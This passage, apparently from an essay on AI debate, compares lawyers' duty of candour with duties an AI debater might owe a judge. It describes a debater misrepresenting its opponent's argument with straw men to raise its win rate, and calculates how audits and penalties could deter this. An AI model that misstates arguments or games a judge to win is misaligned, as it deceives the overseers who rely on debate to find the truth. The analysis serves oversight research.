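Lawyers face a similar temptation, and their professional rules deal with it mainly through a duty of candour to the court. The American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbid lawyers to knowingly make false statements to a court or offer evidence they know to be false. A lawyer must also tell the court about binding legal authority that directly contradicts her client's position if the other side hasn't mentioned it. But outside the formal exchange of evidence, she usually doesn't have to volunteer unfavourable facts, and she never has to improve her opponent's arguments. Other rules protect the opponent from misconduct such as hiding or falsifying evidence.

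A similar duty in AI debate would forbid Bob from knowingly misstating Alice's argument, because he would be telling the judge something false about what she said. He could still refute her argument without mentioning a better one she could have made. He would owe this duty to the judge, so it would apply whether or not one AI system can wrong another.

Two special cases in American law are closer to what the traveller needs. When only one side appears before the court, the lawyer must disclose all the important facts she knows, including those that hurt her client. A consultant is in this position because no opponent is there to supply what it leaves out. The second case is that of prosecutors, who must disclose to the defence evidence that favours the defendant. One common justification is that the state has far greater means to investigate. By analogy, a debater that is much stronger than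 its opponent should share evidence the opponent could not have found, even though sharing such evidence hurts its chances of winning the most.

A debater can lose only its reward, whereas a lawyer who deceives a court can lose her licence. Telling Bob about his duty would probably achieve little, since Kenton and colleagues found that training overrode an instruction to be an honest broker. The developer would have to audit some debates afterwards and penalise straw men. Suppose auditors review one debate in 20 and recognise every straw man. In the first example, an uncorrected straw man raised Bob's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so the penalty would have to be worth more than four wins (0.2 ÷ 0.05). If the auditors missed half the straw men, the penalty would have to exceed eight wins.

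Auditors would only have to compare Bob's version of Alice's argument with her own words, which is usually easier than deciding who is right. For a long proof, even that comparison might need an expert. Large penalties for misstating it would also apply to honest misreadings, so Bob might learn to avoid describing Alice's argument at all.
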